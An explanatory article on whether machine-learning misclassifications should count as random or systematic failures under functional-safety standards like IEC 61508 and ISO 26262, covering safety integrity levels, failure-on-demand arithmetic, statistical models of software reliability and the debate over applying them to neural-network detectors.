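# Are machine learning misclassifications random or systematic failures?

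## What do "random" and "systematic" failure mean, and what depends on the label?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment whose correct working prevents harm, such as a boiler's overpressure shutdown or a car's brake electronics. Its general standard is IEC 61508, which several industries have adapted, including carmakers in ISO 26262. These standards divide failures into two kinds. Random failures occur in hardware, because parts wear out and break at unpredictable times. Systematic failures come from design mistakes and recur whenever the same circumstances do. Engineers quantify random failures and keep them below a limit, but rely on careful development to guard against systematic ones.

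Trained neural networks fit this division badly. Suppose a network detects pedestrians in camera images to trigger a car's emergency brake, and it occasionally misses one. The miss looks like a design fault, because nothing has worn out and the network will miss the same pedestrian if it is given the same image again. But engineers can't point to a wrong line of code, and they can measure the rate of misses over many thousands of test images, much as they measure the failure rate of relays. Safety engineers disagree about which kind of failure this is, and the answer affects what evidence an assessor will ask for before the brake goes on sale.

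### The two definitions

Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list of safety specialists, quoted both definitions from IEC 61508-4, the vocabulary volume of the standard. A random hardware failure is one "occurring at a random time" and resulting from "one or more of the possible degradation mechanisms in the hardware". For example, the contacts of a relay in a shutdown system pit a little each time they switch, until one day they weld shut. Nobody can predict the day a particular relay will fail, but manufacturing tolerances make nominally identical relays wear out after different times, so failures among ten thousand of them occur at a steady, predictable rate. Replacing the failed relay with a new one of the same type repairs the system.

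A systematic failure, by contrast, is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar. Suppose the shutdown system should trip at 10 bar but the programmer typed 11. Every unit sold will then fail to trip when the pressure settles at 10.5 bar. Replacing the controller doesn't help, because the new one runs the same code. According to two notes to the definition, repair without modification will usually leave the cause in place, and a tester can bring on the failure at will by simulating the cause.

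Systematic failures can occur in hardware as well as software. The notes list human error in the specification and in the design, manufacture, installation and operation of hardware among the causes. If a designer puts a five-amp relay in a ten-amp circuit, the contacts burn out physically, but the failure is systematic because it was caused by the choice of relay.

According to another note, every failure of a safety-related system is either a random hardware failure or a systematic failure, so any failure that is not a random hardware failure is systematic. Ladkin warned that "random" here does not have the meaning statisticians give it, but "means that your kit breaks."

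ISO 26262 defines systematic failures in almost the same words, but its definition of random failures differs a little. According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper from a French group of aircraft, railway and car companies, the random kind covers failures that occur unpredictably during the life of a hardware part and follow a probability distribution. The definition refers to this distribution instead of a degradation mechanism. Both standards limit random failures to hardware, and the white paper notes that ISO 26262 covers both kinds for hardware but only systematic failures for software.

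Taken literally, these definitions make a missed pedestrian a systematic failure by default if no hardware has malfunctioned. They don't settle whether the reasons for handling systematic failures differently apply to a trained network. The reason given in a note to IEC 61508-4 is that rates of systematic failure are hard to quantify accurately because the events that lead to them "cannot easily be predicted". This is an empirical generalization that could be true of a wrong threshold but false of a pedestrian detector.

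The wording quoted here comes from the second edition (2010). According to the 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?*, the third edition should appear in early 2027, and its draft vocabulary adds definitions for classes of artificial intelligence software.

### Safety integrity levels and the hardware budget

The reliability required of a safety function depends on how much harm it is meant to prevent. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which engineers identify the hazards, estimate the severity and probability of each, and design until the remaining risk falls below what society tolerates. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 for the most serious risks. Each level sets a numerical target for dangerous failures and a matching degree of rigour in development.

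The targets use two measures. Some functions, like the boiler trip, act only when something goes wrong. If they are needed no more than once a year, their target is an average probability of failure on demand. Functions that operate often or continuously, like electronic braking, have a target frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
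|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each range's upper value is the limit the function must stay below. For example, a SIL 2 trip must fail on fewer than one demand in a hundred. The columns differ by a factor of ten thousand, roughly the number of hours in a year.

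ISO 26262 has its own four levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. The standard's numerical measure is the Probabilistic Metric for Hardware Failure, described in *SISSA* (2024), a paper on monitoring in-car networks. At ASIL D, the usual target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or ten in a billion hours.

These targets apply to a whole safety function, so the designer has to divide them among its parts. The boiler trip has a pressure sensor, a logic unit and a valve, and it works only if all three do. When the parts' failure probabilities are small, the chance that at least one has failed is nearly their sum. If the trip must meet SIL 2, which limits its probability of failure to 10⁻², the designer might allot 35 per cent of that to the sensor, 15 per cent to the logic unit and 50 per cent to the valve.

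To check a part against its share, the engineer needs its rate of dangerous, undetected failures, λ, and the interval between full tests, T. A part that fails at a random time between tests stays failed for half the interval on average, so its probability of failure on demand is about λT/2. The calculation below assumes one test a year (T = 8,760 hours) and uses illustrative failure rates.

| Part | Allotted share | λ per hour | λT/2 |
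|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 × 10⁻³ |
| Logic unit | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Valve | 5.0 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Whole trip | 10.0 × 10⁻³ | | 7.4 × 10⁻³ |

The trip passes with some margin, but the table doesn't include the program inside the logic unit. If the programmer typed 11 bar instead of 10, the boiler would be in danger and the total would still be 7.4 × 10⁻³. If a camera and a trained network replaced the pressure sensor, the network's misses would either count against the sensor's 3.5 × 10⁻³ or belong with errors like the mistyped threshold, which the table doesn't include.

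### Why software normally gets no number

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases...* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard explanation. Software fails systematically because a program that starts from the same internal state and receives the same input will always return the same result. It does not wear out, and ten thousand copies of one program running the same inputs on a test bench would all give the same result.

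The standards require rigour in place of the number. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) describes the principle behind ISO 26262 as the idea that software developed with adequate rigour has an acceptably low risk of hazardous failure. It counts 83 software methods in Part 6 of the standard, including rules for design, coding and fault tolerance, and the required effort rises with the integrity level. Delseny and colleagues explain that stricter rules should make engineers less likely to introduce faults, and that a sufficiently small likelihood of leftover faults then counts as acceptable. Nobody computes that likelihood. An assessor who accepts a program for a SIL 3 function has checked how people built it, and relies on engineering judgement to conclude that it is as dependable as SIL 3 hardware.

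Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible, and that trying to do so draws attention away from the design problems that cause the failures. One of Khlaaf's examples is a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. Such a fault can look erratic from outside, although its cause does not change.

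Kläs and colleagues start from the same premise but conclude that one can estimate how likely a remaining fault is to be activated in operation and compare that estimate with the target. They argue that developers should avoid and remove faults, but that some will remain and add to the real failure rate whether or not anyone quantifies them. Kläs and colleagues think this approach is particularly reasonable for components that learn from data, where remaining faults are likely and good methods exist for estimating how often they cause failures. Khlaaf's objection that this is infeasible is strongest for faults like the race condition, because testers rarely know how often the triggering circumstances occur. It is weaker for a detector that an engineer can run on a hundred thousand labelled photographs, though her worry about neglected design problems applies there just as much.

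### A frozen classifier and its mistakes

A classifier assigns each input to a category, for example by labeling an image as containing a stop sign or not. In supervised learning, developers collect examples labeled with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model gets most of the answers right. If the developers then fix the weights and release the model, it is frozen, meaning it learns nothing further in use. Barring a hardware fault or deliberately added randomness, a frozen model gives the same answer to the same input every time.

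A misclassification is a wrong output for a given input, including when a detector misses an object. In the notation of Delseny and colleagues, a trained model *f̂* given an input *X* with correct answer *Y* scores 1 if *f̂*(*X*) ≠ *Y* and 0 otherwise. The generalisation error is the average of this score over the inputs that the system receives in use. The next section covers how a fixed program can have such an average.

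Not every misclassification threatens safety. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop at stop signs. If the classifier reports a sign where there is none, the car stops needlessly. The dangerous error is missing a sign, but only if the component does not also flag its answer as doubtful.

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) distinguishes three causes of a wrong output. The computer running the model may have a hardware fault, such as a memory cell that flips a bit in the weights, or the code may have a bug. Existing standards deal with both. The third possibility is that the computer and code work correctly, but the trained model maps the image to the wrong answer. Burton attributes this to an insufficiency in the model that certain inputs expose. Engineers use the term "functional insufficiency" for a limit in specification or performance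 that can cause harm even though nothing has broken.

The dispute concerns these insufficiencies, for which the National Academies list several causes. Training data may have gaps, learning algorithms favour common cases over rare ones, and people mislabel images. Sometimes a model relies on the wrong clue, as when a system for telling bears from dogs turned out to be using snow in the background. The National Academies committee concluded that such perception systems "will never be perfect" and that designers must plan for this.

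### What the label decides

Three decisions follow from the label.

| Decision | Random hardware failure | Systematic failure |
|---|---|---|
| May a number go into the budget? | Yes, from field or test data | Normally no; the developer shows rigour instead |
| Does a duplicate part improve the number? | Yes, so far as the parts fail independently | No; identical copies fail together |
| Must somebody remove the cause of a known failure? | No; a like-for-like replacement will do while the rate holds | In principle yes, and on every unit |

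The first row concerns whether a developer can offer a measured error rate as evidence at all. If misclassifications count as random, a rate of two missed signs in a thousand can be counted toward the system's allowed failure rate. If they count as systematic, the same rate is evidence of faults in development, and the assessor will examine how the team chose its data, what it specified and how it reviewed the result.

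Redundancy can help even more. Suppose the boiler has two pressure sensors, either of which can trip it, and each fails on demand with probability 2.6 × 10⁻³. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, part of the manual for a safety-analysis tool, explains independent failures as those whose joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that both fail is therefore about 7 × 10⁻⁶. The exact figure is slightly higher, because two sensors tested on the same day are most likely to be dead together just before the next test. The second sensor makes the calculated probability of a sensing failure several hundred times lower, but adding a second controller with the same mistyped threshold as the first gives no such improvement.

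Redundancy can still help against systematic faults, but the benefit is less development effort rather than a lower calculated probability of failure. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) allows a designer to split a safety requirement between redundant elements and develop each to a lower ASIL, provided that they are sufficiently independent. This procedure, called ASIL decomposition, does not apply to the requirements for random hardware failures, according to a note in the standard.

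For a developer with a finished model, the label matters most in the last row of the table. A maintenance team that finds a dead relay replaces it, and nobody redesigns the relay unless such failures become more frequent than predicted. A wrong threshold, however, is a defect that somebody has to correct everywhere. In the example of Kläs and colleagues, the classifier may miss at most two stop signs in a thousand, and for 99.99 per cent confidence that it meets this limit, it must miss fewer than 149 in a test of 100,000 images. A model with 140 misses passes, and if those misses count as random failures, the developer has nothing more to do. If they count as systematic, the developer has 140 images of known, repeatable failures and has to explain why the car is going on the road with them.

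### Three questions in one word

Calling a failure "random" or "systematic" answers three questions: what caused it, whether a probability may describe it, and whether the calculations engineers use for hardware, which assume a constant failure rate and independent parts, apply to it. For an ordinary relay the answers are wear, yes and yes, while for ordinary code they have been a design mistake, no and no. Because the answers nearly always came in one of these two sets, a single word could cover all three.

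Even for hardware, calling a failure random does not establish that its rate is constant or that it is independent of other failures. *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, describes a component's failure rate as constant only during its useful life. Weak specimens fail more often early on, and wear raises the rate again at the end. An old relay still fails through degradation, and a probability still describes it, but a calculation that assumes a constant rate gives the wrong answer. Failures may also be dependent. If the two pressure sensors share a damp cabinet, and one sensor failure in twenty comes from damp that disables both, the chance of both failing is at least 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, roughly twenty times the product of their individual failure probabilities.

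A failure caused by the mistyped threshold can have a probability too. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, gives the definition from ISO/TR 12489, a technical report on the reliability of safety systems. A note there describes systematic failures as those that occur with a probability of 1 when certain conditions hold. The probability of such a failure is therefore the probability that its conditions hold. If the plant's records show that 3 out of 40 past pressure rises levelled off between 10 and 11 bar, a reasonable estimate is that the trip will fail on 7.5 per cent of demands. The cause is still a design mistake. Usually nobody would make this estimate, because anyone who knew about the mistake would correct it instead.

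Much of the disagreement about machine learning comes from answering one of these questions with evidence about another. Delseny and colleagues conclude that machine learning suffers from random errors as well as systematic ones, and so does not fit present software standards. They argue that learning is statistical, since a different sample of training data would have given a different model. That is true, but it concerns how the model was produced. Kläs and colleagues observe that once the weights are frozen, a learned component gives the same output for the same input, like any other program. Khlaaf cites the "non-deterministic behavior" of models as a reason not to apply hardware techniques to them, but those techniques were designed for unpredictable parts. Her better argument is that such techniques examine parts one at a time and so overlook harm that arises from the design of the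 whole system.

A safety engineer may therefore hold that the design caused a missed pedestrian, that a probability describes the failure well, and that the hardware formulas still do not apply. Neither standard class was designed for that combination. The term "quasi-random failure" partly covers it. The term refers to a failure that has a systematic cause but that engineers describe with a probability, because the inputs that trigger it arrive at random. A failure can be quasi-random whether or not those inputs arrive at a constant rate, and whether or not two detectors looking at the same pedestrian fail independently.

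## How can a program that always gives the same answer have a failure probability?

The probability of a quasi-random failure comes from the inputs. Nobody knows which image the camera will deliver next, but an engineer who knew how often each image occurs and which images the detector gets wrong could calculate how often it fails.

### Adding up the wrong inputs

The calculation needs three things. The trained network is a function *f* that assigns an answer to every possible input *x*. A second function, *g*, assigns the correct answer. The operational profile, *O*, is the probability distribution of the inputs the system meets in use, so *O*(*x*) is the chance that the next input is *x*, and all these chances add up to 1. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, combine the three in a single sum, which in this notation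 is:

*p* = Σ *O*(*x*), taken over every *x* for which *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*)

In words, the failure probability is the total probability of all the inputs on which the network is wrong.

Two fields have a name for this sum. Machine learning researchers call it the generalisation error, which is the average zero-one loss over the profile, where a wrong answer scores 1 and a right answer scores 0. Each input the classifier gets wrong contributes its probability *O*(*x*) to that average and the rest contribute nothing, so the average is *p*. Safety engineers call it the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safety function fails when it is next called upon. If the next demand is drawn at random from the profile, the function fails exactly when the draw is an input it gets wrong, which has probability *p*. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the two terms interchangeably for a classifier.

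The sum doesn't require *f* to behave randomly. For any particular image the chance of failure is either 0 or 1, and a value in between applies only before anyone knows which image a demand will bring. Zhao and colleagues also interpret *p* as a frequency, the proportion of failures that an endless series of independently selected demands would settle towards. They distinguish this uncertainty about the world from an assessor's uncertainty about *p* itself. An assessor may doubt whether *p* is below 10⁻⁴, and more evidence can reduce that doubt without changing *p*.

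The match with IEC 61508 is a little looser than Zhao and colleagues suggest. In *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, Ladkin explains that the standard's average probability of failure on demand measures unavailability and was written mainly for hardware, which is periodically tested and repaired. The boiler trip's λT/2 comes from this measure. A welded relay fails on every demand until somebody replaces it, and testing it twice as often halves λT/2. A network that misses one pedestrian may detect the next one a second later, and periodic tests do not change *p*, so λT/2 has no counterpart for the network. Still, λT/2 and *p* both give the chance that the next demand fails, so an engineer can compare either with the same target.

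### One detector in two places

Suppose a pedestrian detector misses everyone who has a low sun behind them and detects everyone else. Each pedestrian who steps into the car's path counts as one demand. If the sun is low behind the pedestrian in 0.5 per cent of demands, the failure probability is 0.005 × 1 + 0.995 × 0 = 0.005. If the owner moves to a city with long east-west avenues, where this happens in 5 per cent of demands, the failure probability rises to 0.05.

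| Where the car drives | Demands in low sun | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Underground car park | 0% | 0 |
| First city | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Second city | 5% | 0.05 |

The network's weights are the same in all three places. If the detector were a whole safety function, its failure probability would fall in the SIL 2 range in the first city and the SIL 1 range in the second. In the car park it would never fail, although the defect would still be there. The failure probability depends on both the network and its environment, so a figure that a supplier quotes for the network alone is incomplete.

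Probabilities in general depend on the circumstances. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) illustrates this with a healthy man of sixty who is about to take two strides forward. His chance of dying depends on whether he is standing on his lawn, at a tram stop or on the parapet of a fifty-storey building, so we can't usefully estimate it without knowing where he is.

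Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of pedestrians in rain, and 10 per cent of demands occur in rain. Rain then adds 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 to the failure probability. The network always gives the same answer for the same image, so the 2 per cent is the share of rainy images that it always gets wrong. If engineers divided the images more finely, by how wet the lens was or how dark the pedestrian's coat was, the miss rate in each group would tend to move towards 0 or 1, the only possible values for a single image.

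A test set also has a profile, even if nobody chose it. A team that tests the low-sun detector on photographs taken around noon will measure a failure probability of zero. A team that suspects a weakness in low sun and fills a quarter of its test set with low-sun images will measure 0.25. Both figures differ from the failure probability in use, which the second team can calculate by multiplying its miss rate in low sun by the share of low-sun images on the road. The first team has no low-sun images from which to measure that miss rate.

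### Ordinary software set the precedent

Engineers were assigning failure probabilities to deterministic programs long before anyone proposed a neural network for a safety function. Bev Littlewood, of City University London, published a model of software reliability with a colleague in 1973. He and others developed the argument above for programs instead of networks.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, consider a program whose output depends only on its input. They define a score that is 1 when the output for input *d* is correct and 0 when it is not. The score depends only on *d*, which is exactly what they mean by calling software failures systematic. They then introduce a probability distribution over inputs and define the probability of failure on demand as the chance that an input drawn from it has score 0. A program that fails systematically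 can therefore have a failure probability, because the input is random.

In *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, Ladkin (2017) makes the same point with an urn. Each run of the program adds a ball marked with one number for the run and another for the input. The ball is white if the output was correct and black if it was wrong. After a thousand runs of the low-sun detector in the first city, the urn would hold about 995 white balls and 5 black ones. Each ball's colour is fixed, just as the program never changes its answer to a given input. But if someone repeatedly stirs the urn, draws a ball without looking and puts it back, the chance of drawing black is about 5 in 1,000 each time.

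A series of such draws is a Bernoulli process, a sequence of independent trials with two possible outcomes and the same probability of failure, *p*, each time, like repeated tosses of one coin. The chance that the first failure comes on demand *k* is (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹ × *p*, because *k* − 1 successes must come first. The average number of demands up to and including the first failure is 1/*p*. With *p* = 0.005 the average is 200 demands, and there is about a 37 per cent chance of getting through the first 200 without a failure. Because the trials are independent, a long run of successes does not make a failure more likely on the next demand.

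For software that runs continuously, Ladkin and Littlewood use the Poisson process, in which failures arrive at a constant rate per hour. It is the limit of the Bernoulli process when demands come very quickly and each is very unlikely to fail. A digital controller that samples its sensors several hundred times a second fits this description. The time to the first failure follows the same exponential law that reliability engineers use for relays during their useful life, although the program does not wear out.

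Engineers have used the model on real safety equipment. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, cite the software-based primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. It had to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻³, because a hard-wired secondary system backed it up, and statistical testing eventually demonstrated that figure with high confidence. They consider the assumptions of a Bernoulli process reasonable for reactor protection, because demands may come a year apart, so it is hard to see how the outcome of one could affect the next, and there are good arguments that *p* stays about the same for some time.

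### Annex D and its conditions

IEC 61508 contains a version of this model, even though the standard normally requires rigour in software development rather than a failure probability. Annex D of Part 7, the volume on techniques, gives optional guidance on judging previously developed software from its record in use. The annex's main table lists how many failure-free demands or hours of operation support a claim to each SIL.

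Almost nobody who writes about the annex seems satisfied with it. Ladkin thinks it tells engineers far too little about when the numbers apply. In the slides *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin (2016) says that the annex had not changed since 1997 and that it confuses the Bernoulli model with the Poisson model. Littlewood and Strigini found another mistake in the table, which gives confidence intervals with both an upper and a lower limit, although a user only needs to know how confident to be that *p* lies below an upper limit. On a mailing list for safety specialists, a contributor to the thread *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* reported that nearly everyone agreed the annex is not enough, but that there was a lot of disagreement about what to add.

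Ladkin and Littlewood list what an engineer must establish before using the mathematics:

- The output depends only on the current input, or the program returns to a known starting state before each demand.
- The outcome of each demand is independent of the outcomes before it.
- The probability of failure stays constant, which means that future inputs follow the same distribution as the recorded ones.
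- The record includes every failure, even one that another fault has masked.
- No unrecorded influence affects the output.

Many programs with a memory can still satisfy the first condition. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a protection function that reacts when a temperature rises too fast. It has to remember earlier readings to measure the rise, but if the program clears its memory at predetermined points, an engineer can treat the sequence of readings between two resets as one input.

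Ladkin and Littlewood give a real-time operating system as an example where the method fails. A client has logged about 10⁸ hours without a failure of a particular function and wants to use the system at SIL 3. The only plausible trial is a complete run from start-up to shutdown, and its input is everything the system received during that run, including the timing. Hardly any such sequence will occur twice, and Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how the client could show that the new application will supply the same distribution of inputs. Ladkin's colleague Bernd Sieker also pointed out that the Linux kernel deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to seed its random-number generator, so its runs do not begin in the same state. Annex D nevertheless recommends the method for operating systems.

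Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs has to be identical, because a single new input can matter. Some software has a maintenance mode that a special combination of inputs switches on, and the critical function doesn't work in that mode. The supplier's log probably contains no such episodes. If the combination occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will occasionally fail, even though every other input is distributed as before.

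Unrecorded influences are hard to rule out. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a piece of software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Ladkin's 2022 article describes a similar trial at sea in which a ship's radar failed. The manufacturer had said that the radar did not use satellite signals, but the experimenters traced the dependence to one small component made by another company.

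The sum for *p* requires fewer of these conditions than the Bernoulli formulas do. In the second city, low-sun misses will come in bunches, with several on one clear evening and none during a cloudy week. If the profile stays the same, the share of missed pedestrians over a long period is still 5 per cent, because the order of the terms does not affect an average. But successive outcomes are no longer independent, so the formula for the wait until the first failure is wrong, and so are confidence calculations based on it.

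### Objections from practising engineers

Daniels and Tudor (2022) give the fullest criticism of the model in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They accept that a program either succeeds or fails, but deny that its probability of success is normally the same on every run. In one of their examples, a program has a counter that goes up by one on each run and returns to zero after 65,535. The program works 65,535 times in a row and fails the next time. In another, a program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without fault for 35,040 hours by 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. Daniels and Tudor conclude that treating software execution as a Bernoulli process is "fundamentally flawed". They also note that DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, does not let developers use software failure rates in the way that they use hardware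 rates.

Ladkin replied that both examples violate the model's assumptions. In the counter program, each run changes the starting state of the next, so the runs are not independent trials. The date is an input to the other program, and every future date lies outside the recorded profile, so four years of past dates are no evidence of how the program will handle future ones. Littlewood and Strigini call the neglect of dates a textbook mistake, which is a reason to sample properly, not to abandon statistics. They agree with Daniels and Tudor that no practicable amount of testing before a system enters service can demonstrate a failure probability near 10⁻⁹, the figure in aviation guidance for catastrophic failures. But they object that Daniels and Tudor extend this conclusion to systems with much more modest targets, such as Sizewell B's.

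Ladkin, Littlewood and Strigini have the stronger logical argument, because an example that violates a model's assumptions does not refute the model. But the examples are relevant to whether an engineer can tell in advance that the assumptions hold. The dependence on leap years is obvious once someone mentions it, and the radar's manufacturer did not know what its product depended on. Daniels and Tudor also think the assumption might be justified for a software interlock that keeps no state, an exception that matters for neural networks.

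Other critics object to the idea of a failure rate for software. Tudor (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a contribution to the same mailing list, called it "a nonsense" to speak of software reliability as if software failed like hardware, and argued that the British nuclear figures apply to whole systems. Ladkin and Littlewood agree that a safety function always includes hardware, but add that if the whole function must meet a reliability target, its software must meet one too. Jones (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, a reply on the list to a draft by Ladkin and Littlewood, wanted engineers to find out which distribution their data follow instead of starting from the Bernoulli or Poisson model. Jones (2022), in *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*, complained that the data needed to validate reliability models are lacking. This gap is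 serious because a plausible derivation does not establish that real programs fail as the model predicts.

The confidence levels in Annex D do not require every input to be equally likely, but they do require the test sample to have the same distribution as the demands in service, which is the annex's first prerequisite. In Ladkin's urn, every ball must be equally likely to be drawn, but the balls stand for runs, and many of them may carry the same input. Common inputs therefore get more balls than rare ones. This answers part of an objection that rests on confusing equally likely runs with equally likely inputs. *Effects of Non-Uniform Software Input Sampling on Confidence Levels Achieved*, from the certification company exida, reported simulations in which the confidence levels no longer held when the sampled inputs were not uniformly distributed.

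Refusing to use statistics has a drawback too. Ladkin describes a colleague whose company makes sensors for industrial plants. Their software has not caused a failure in decades, but it is older than IEC 61508, so its development did not follow the process the standard now requires. Under a strict reading of the standard, the company would have to rewrite the software before using the sensors in a new safety function, replacing a program that has an excellent record with one that might contain new bugs.

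### What changes with a neural network

A frozen image classifier fits the formal model better than most software does. It usually processes each image from the same starting state, so the counter example does not apply, and the classifier is like the stateless interlock that Daniels and Tudor were willing to exempt. A network that combines several video frames has memory, but if it resets that memory before each sequence, an engineer can treat the whole sequence as one input, as with the temperature readings.

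In *Failure Modes in ML* (2019), Ladkin doubted whether such networks are deterministic. He was answering Bruce Hunter, who had traced machine learning failures deterministically to the learning process, the environment and the data. Ladkin argued that a network performs trillions of calculations with rounded numbers, and he doubted anyone could determine the effect of the rounding. Rounding is repeatable if the same processor performs the same operations in the same order, but parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time. An image close to the boundary between two answers could then be classified differently from one run to the next. To include such an image in the sum, an engineer would score it by how often the answer is wrong, say 0.3, instead of 0 or 1, and multiply by *O*(*x*) as before.

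The conditions on the environment are harder to satisfy. Ladkin notes that regulators, manufacturers and operators of reactor shutdown devices believe decades of experience have taught them what demands to expect. No comparable record exists for everything a car's camera might face, and those conditions change with fashions, vehicles and road signs. Kläs and colleagues propose assuming that the classifier fails on every image from outside the tested conditions, such as one from across a border where the signs differ. In their example, a classifier may miss at most 0.002 of stop signs. If experts estimate that 0.0005 of the images will come from outside the tested conditions, the limit for the tested conditions falls to (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015. A program without memory therefore doesn't need the identical distribution that Ladkin and Littlewood demand, provided that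 somebody can put a trustworthy limit on the share of inputs from outside the tested conditions. That limit depends on expert judgement, because the test data contain no information about it.

#### No specification to check against

The larger differences concern *g*, the function that supplies the right answers. For the boiler trip, *g* is one line in a specification, "trip at 10 bar", but there is no such line for "pedestrian". Ladkin's *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) distinguishes precise domains, where every question has a definite answer, from vague ones, and includes neural networks among the techniques for modelling vague domains. His example is a network that sorts medical scans into normal and abnormal. It may well be accurate, but the only way to find out is to compare its results with expert judgement and with what later happens to the patients.

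In practice, the labels that people give to test images stand in for *g*, and labels can be wrong, which undermines the condition that somebody detects every failure. Suppose a test includes 100,000 pedestrians and the labellers overlook 200 of them, mostly dim figures at the edge of the picture. If the detector misses 500 of the 99,800 labelled pedestrians, the measured failure probability is about 0.005. If it also misses the 200 unlabelled ones, as seems likely, the true value is 0.007, but the test results would not show the difference.

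Some images also have no right answer. Zhao and colleagues split the generalisation error into three parts. The first is the gap between the trained network and the best network its architecture allows, which better training can narrow. The second is the gap between that best network and the best possible classifier, which depends on the choice of architecture. The third is the Bayes error, which no classifier can remove. It arises when people label the same image differently. If three labellers in five call a shape at dusk a pedestrian, even the best answer disagrees with two of them. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because if a single correct function *g* existed, a perfect classifier would be *g* and the Bayes error would be zero. A threshold of 11 bar instead of 10 doesn't raise this difficulty, because nobody disputes what the program should have done.

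#### A very large input space

A pressure sensor that reports a 12-bit number can send only 4,096 different readings. A tester could run the program on all of them, list the ones it gets wrong, and use the plant's records to add up their probabilities as the formula prescribes. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, each with 256 possible values. The number of possible images has more than two million digits, so nobody could test them all to list the ones the program gets wrong.

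A random sample of images from the profile gives an estimate of *p* whose precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the number of possible images. Similarly, a poll of a thousand voters can estimate a party's support about as precisely in a country of a hundred million voters as in a country of one million, and the people polled need not be the ones who later vote. The test images and future images need only come from the same distribution. Ladkin and Littlewood set a stricter condition for operating systems, writing that exactly the recorded subset of inputs must occur again. That condition would rule out any statistical test of a camera system, since no photograph ever repeats to the last pixel.

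The input space is too large for anyone to give a complete account of where the failures lie. The low-sun detector was easy to analyse because its wrong inputs shared a property we could describe. A real network's wrong inputs may share no such property. The team then can't adjust *p* for a new city by looking up a figure, as it could with how often the sun is low, and has to collect a new sample there.

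#### Faults without a location

A programmer who corrects the mistyped threshold also removes its contribution to *p*. Zhao and colleagues point out that a network, by contrast, has no explicit, traceable link from requirements to code, only a training set that describes the task incompletely. When the network misses a pedestrian, the error comes from millions of weights that also produce its correct answers. The developer can't simply delete the fault, so its probability remains worth knowing for as long as the network is in service.

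Trying to correct a program also affects the evidence about its failure probability. Daniels and Tudor say that any change to a program restarts the count of failure-free operation, unless the developer can justify keeping the old results. That is easy to justify for the boiler trip, because the programmer changed only one number. If a team retrains its detector with more low-sun images, the weights change throughout, and the new network may detect pedestrians in low sun but miss others that the old one detected. Ladkin's 2024 article mentions research by Ross Anderson's group on networks whose decisions depend on the order of the training examples, so even retraining on the same data can produce a network that fails on different inputs. Each retrained network is a new *f*, and the team has to estimate its failure probability again.

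## What is the case for treating misclassifications as quasi-random failures?

Developers expect a trained detector to make some errors, and they hold back test images to find out how often it does. Engineers who want to treat misclassifications as quasi-random failures argue that this remaining error is unavoidable, that a test can measure it, and that a risk calculation that leaves it out gives too low a figure.

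### An error missing from the sum

The boiler trip shows how far off the figure can be. Its calculated failure probability was 7.4 × 10⁻³, within the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻². Suppose the operator replaces the pressure sensor with an equally reliable camera and a network trained to read a dial. If the network misreads 4 in 1,000 dangerous pressures as safe, the trip fails on about 11.4 × 10⁻³ of demands and reaches only SIL 1. An assessor who classes the misreadings as systematic and leaves them out will still calculate 7.4 × 10⁻³ and accept the trip for SIL 2. People working beside the boiler face the same danger whether a stuck valve or a misread dial stops the trip from acting.

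Faults that survive development add to the real failure rate, so Kläs and colleagues would give a learned component its own target failure rate. They would start from the target for the whole safety function and use ordinary methods to work out what share the network may have. One such method is fault tree analysis, which traces how failures of parts combine into a dangerous event. The function's target can come from an existing standard or from a comparison of risks, such as the rule that an automated system must do less harm than whatever it replaces.

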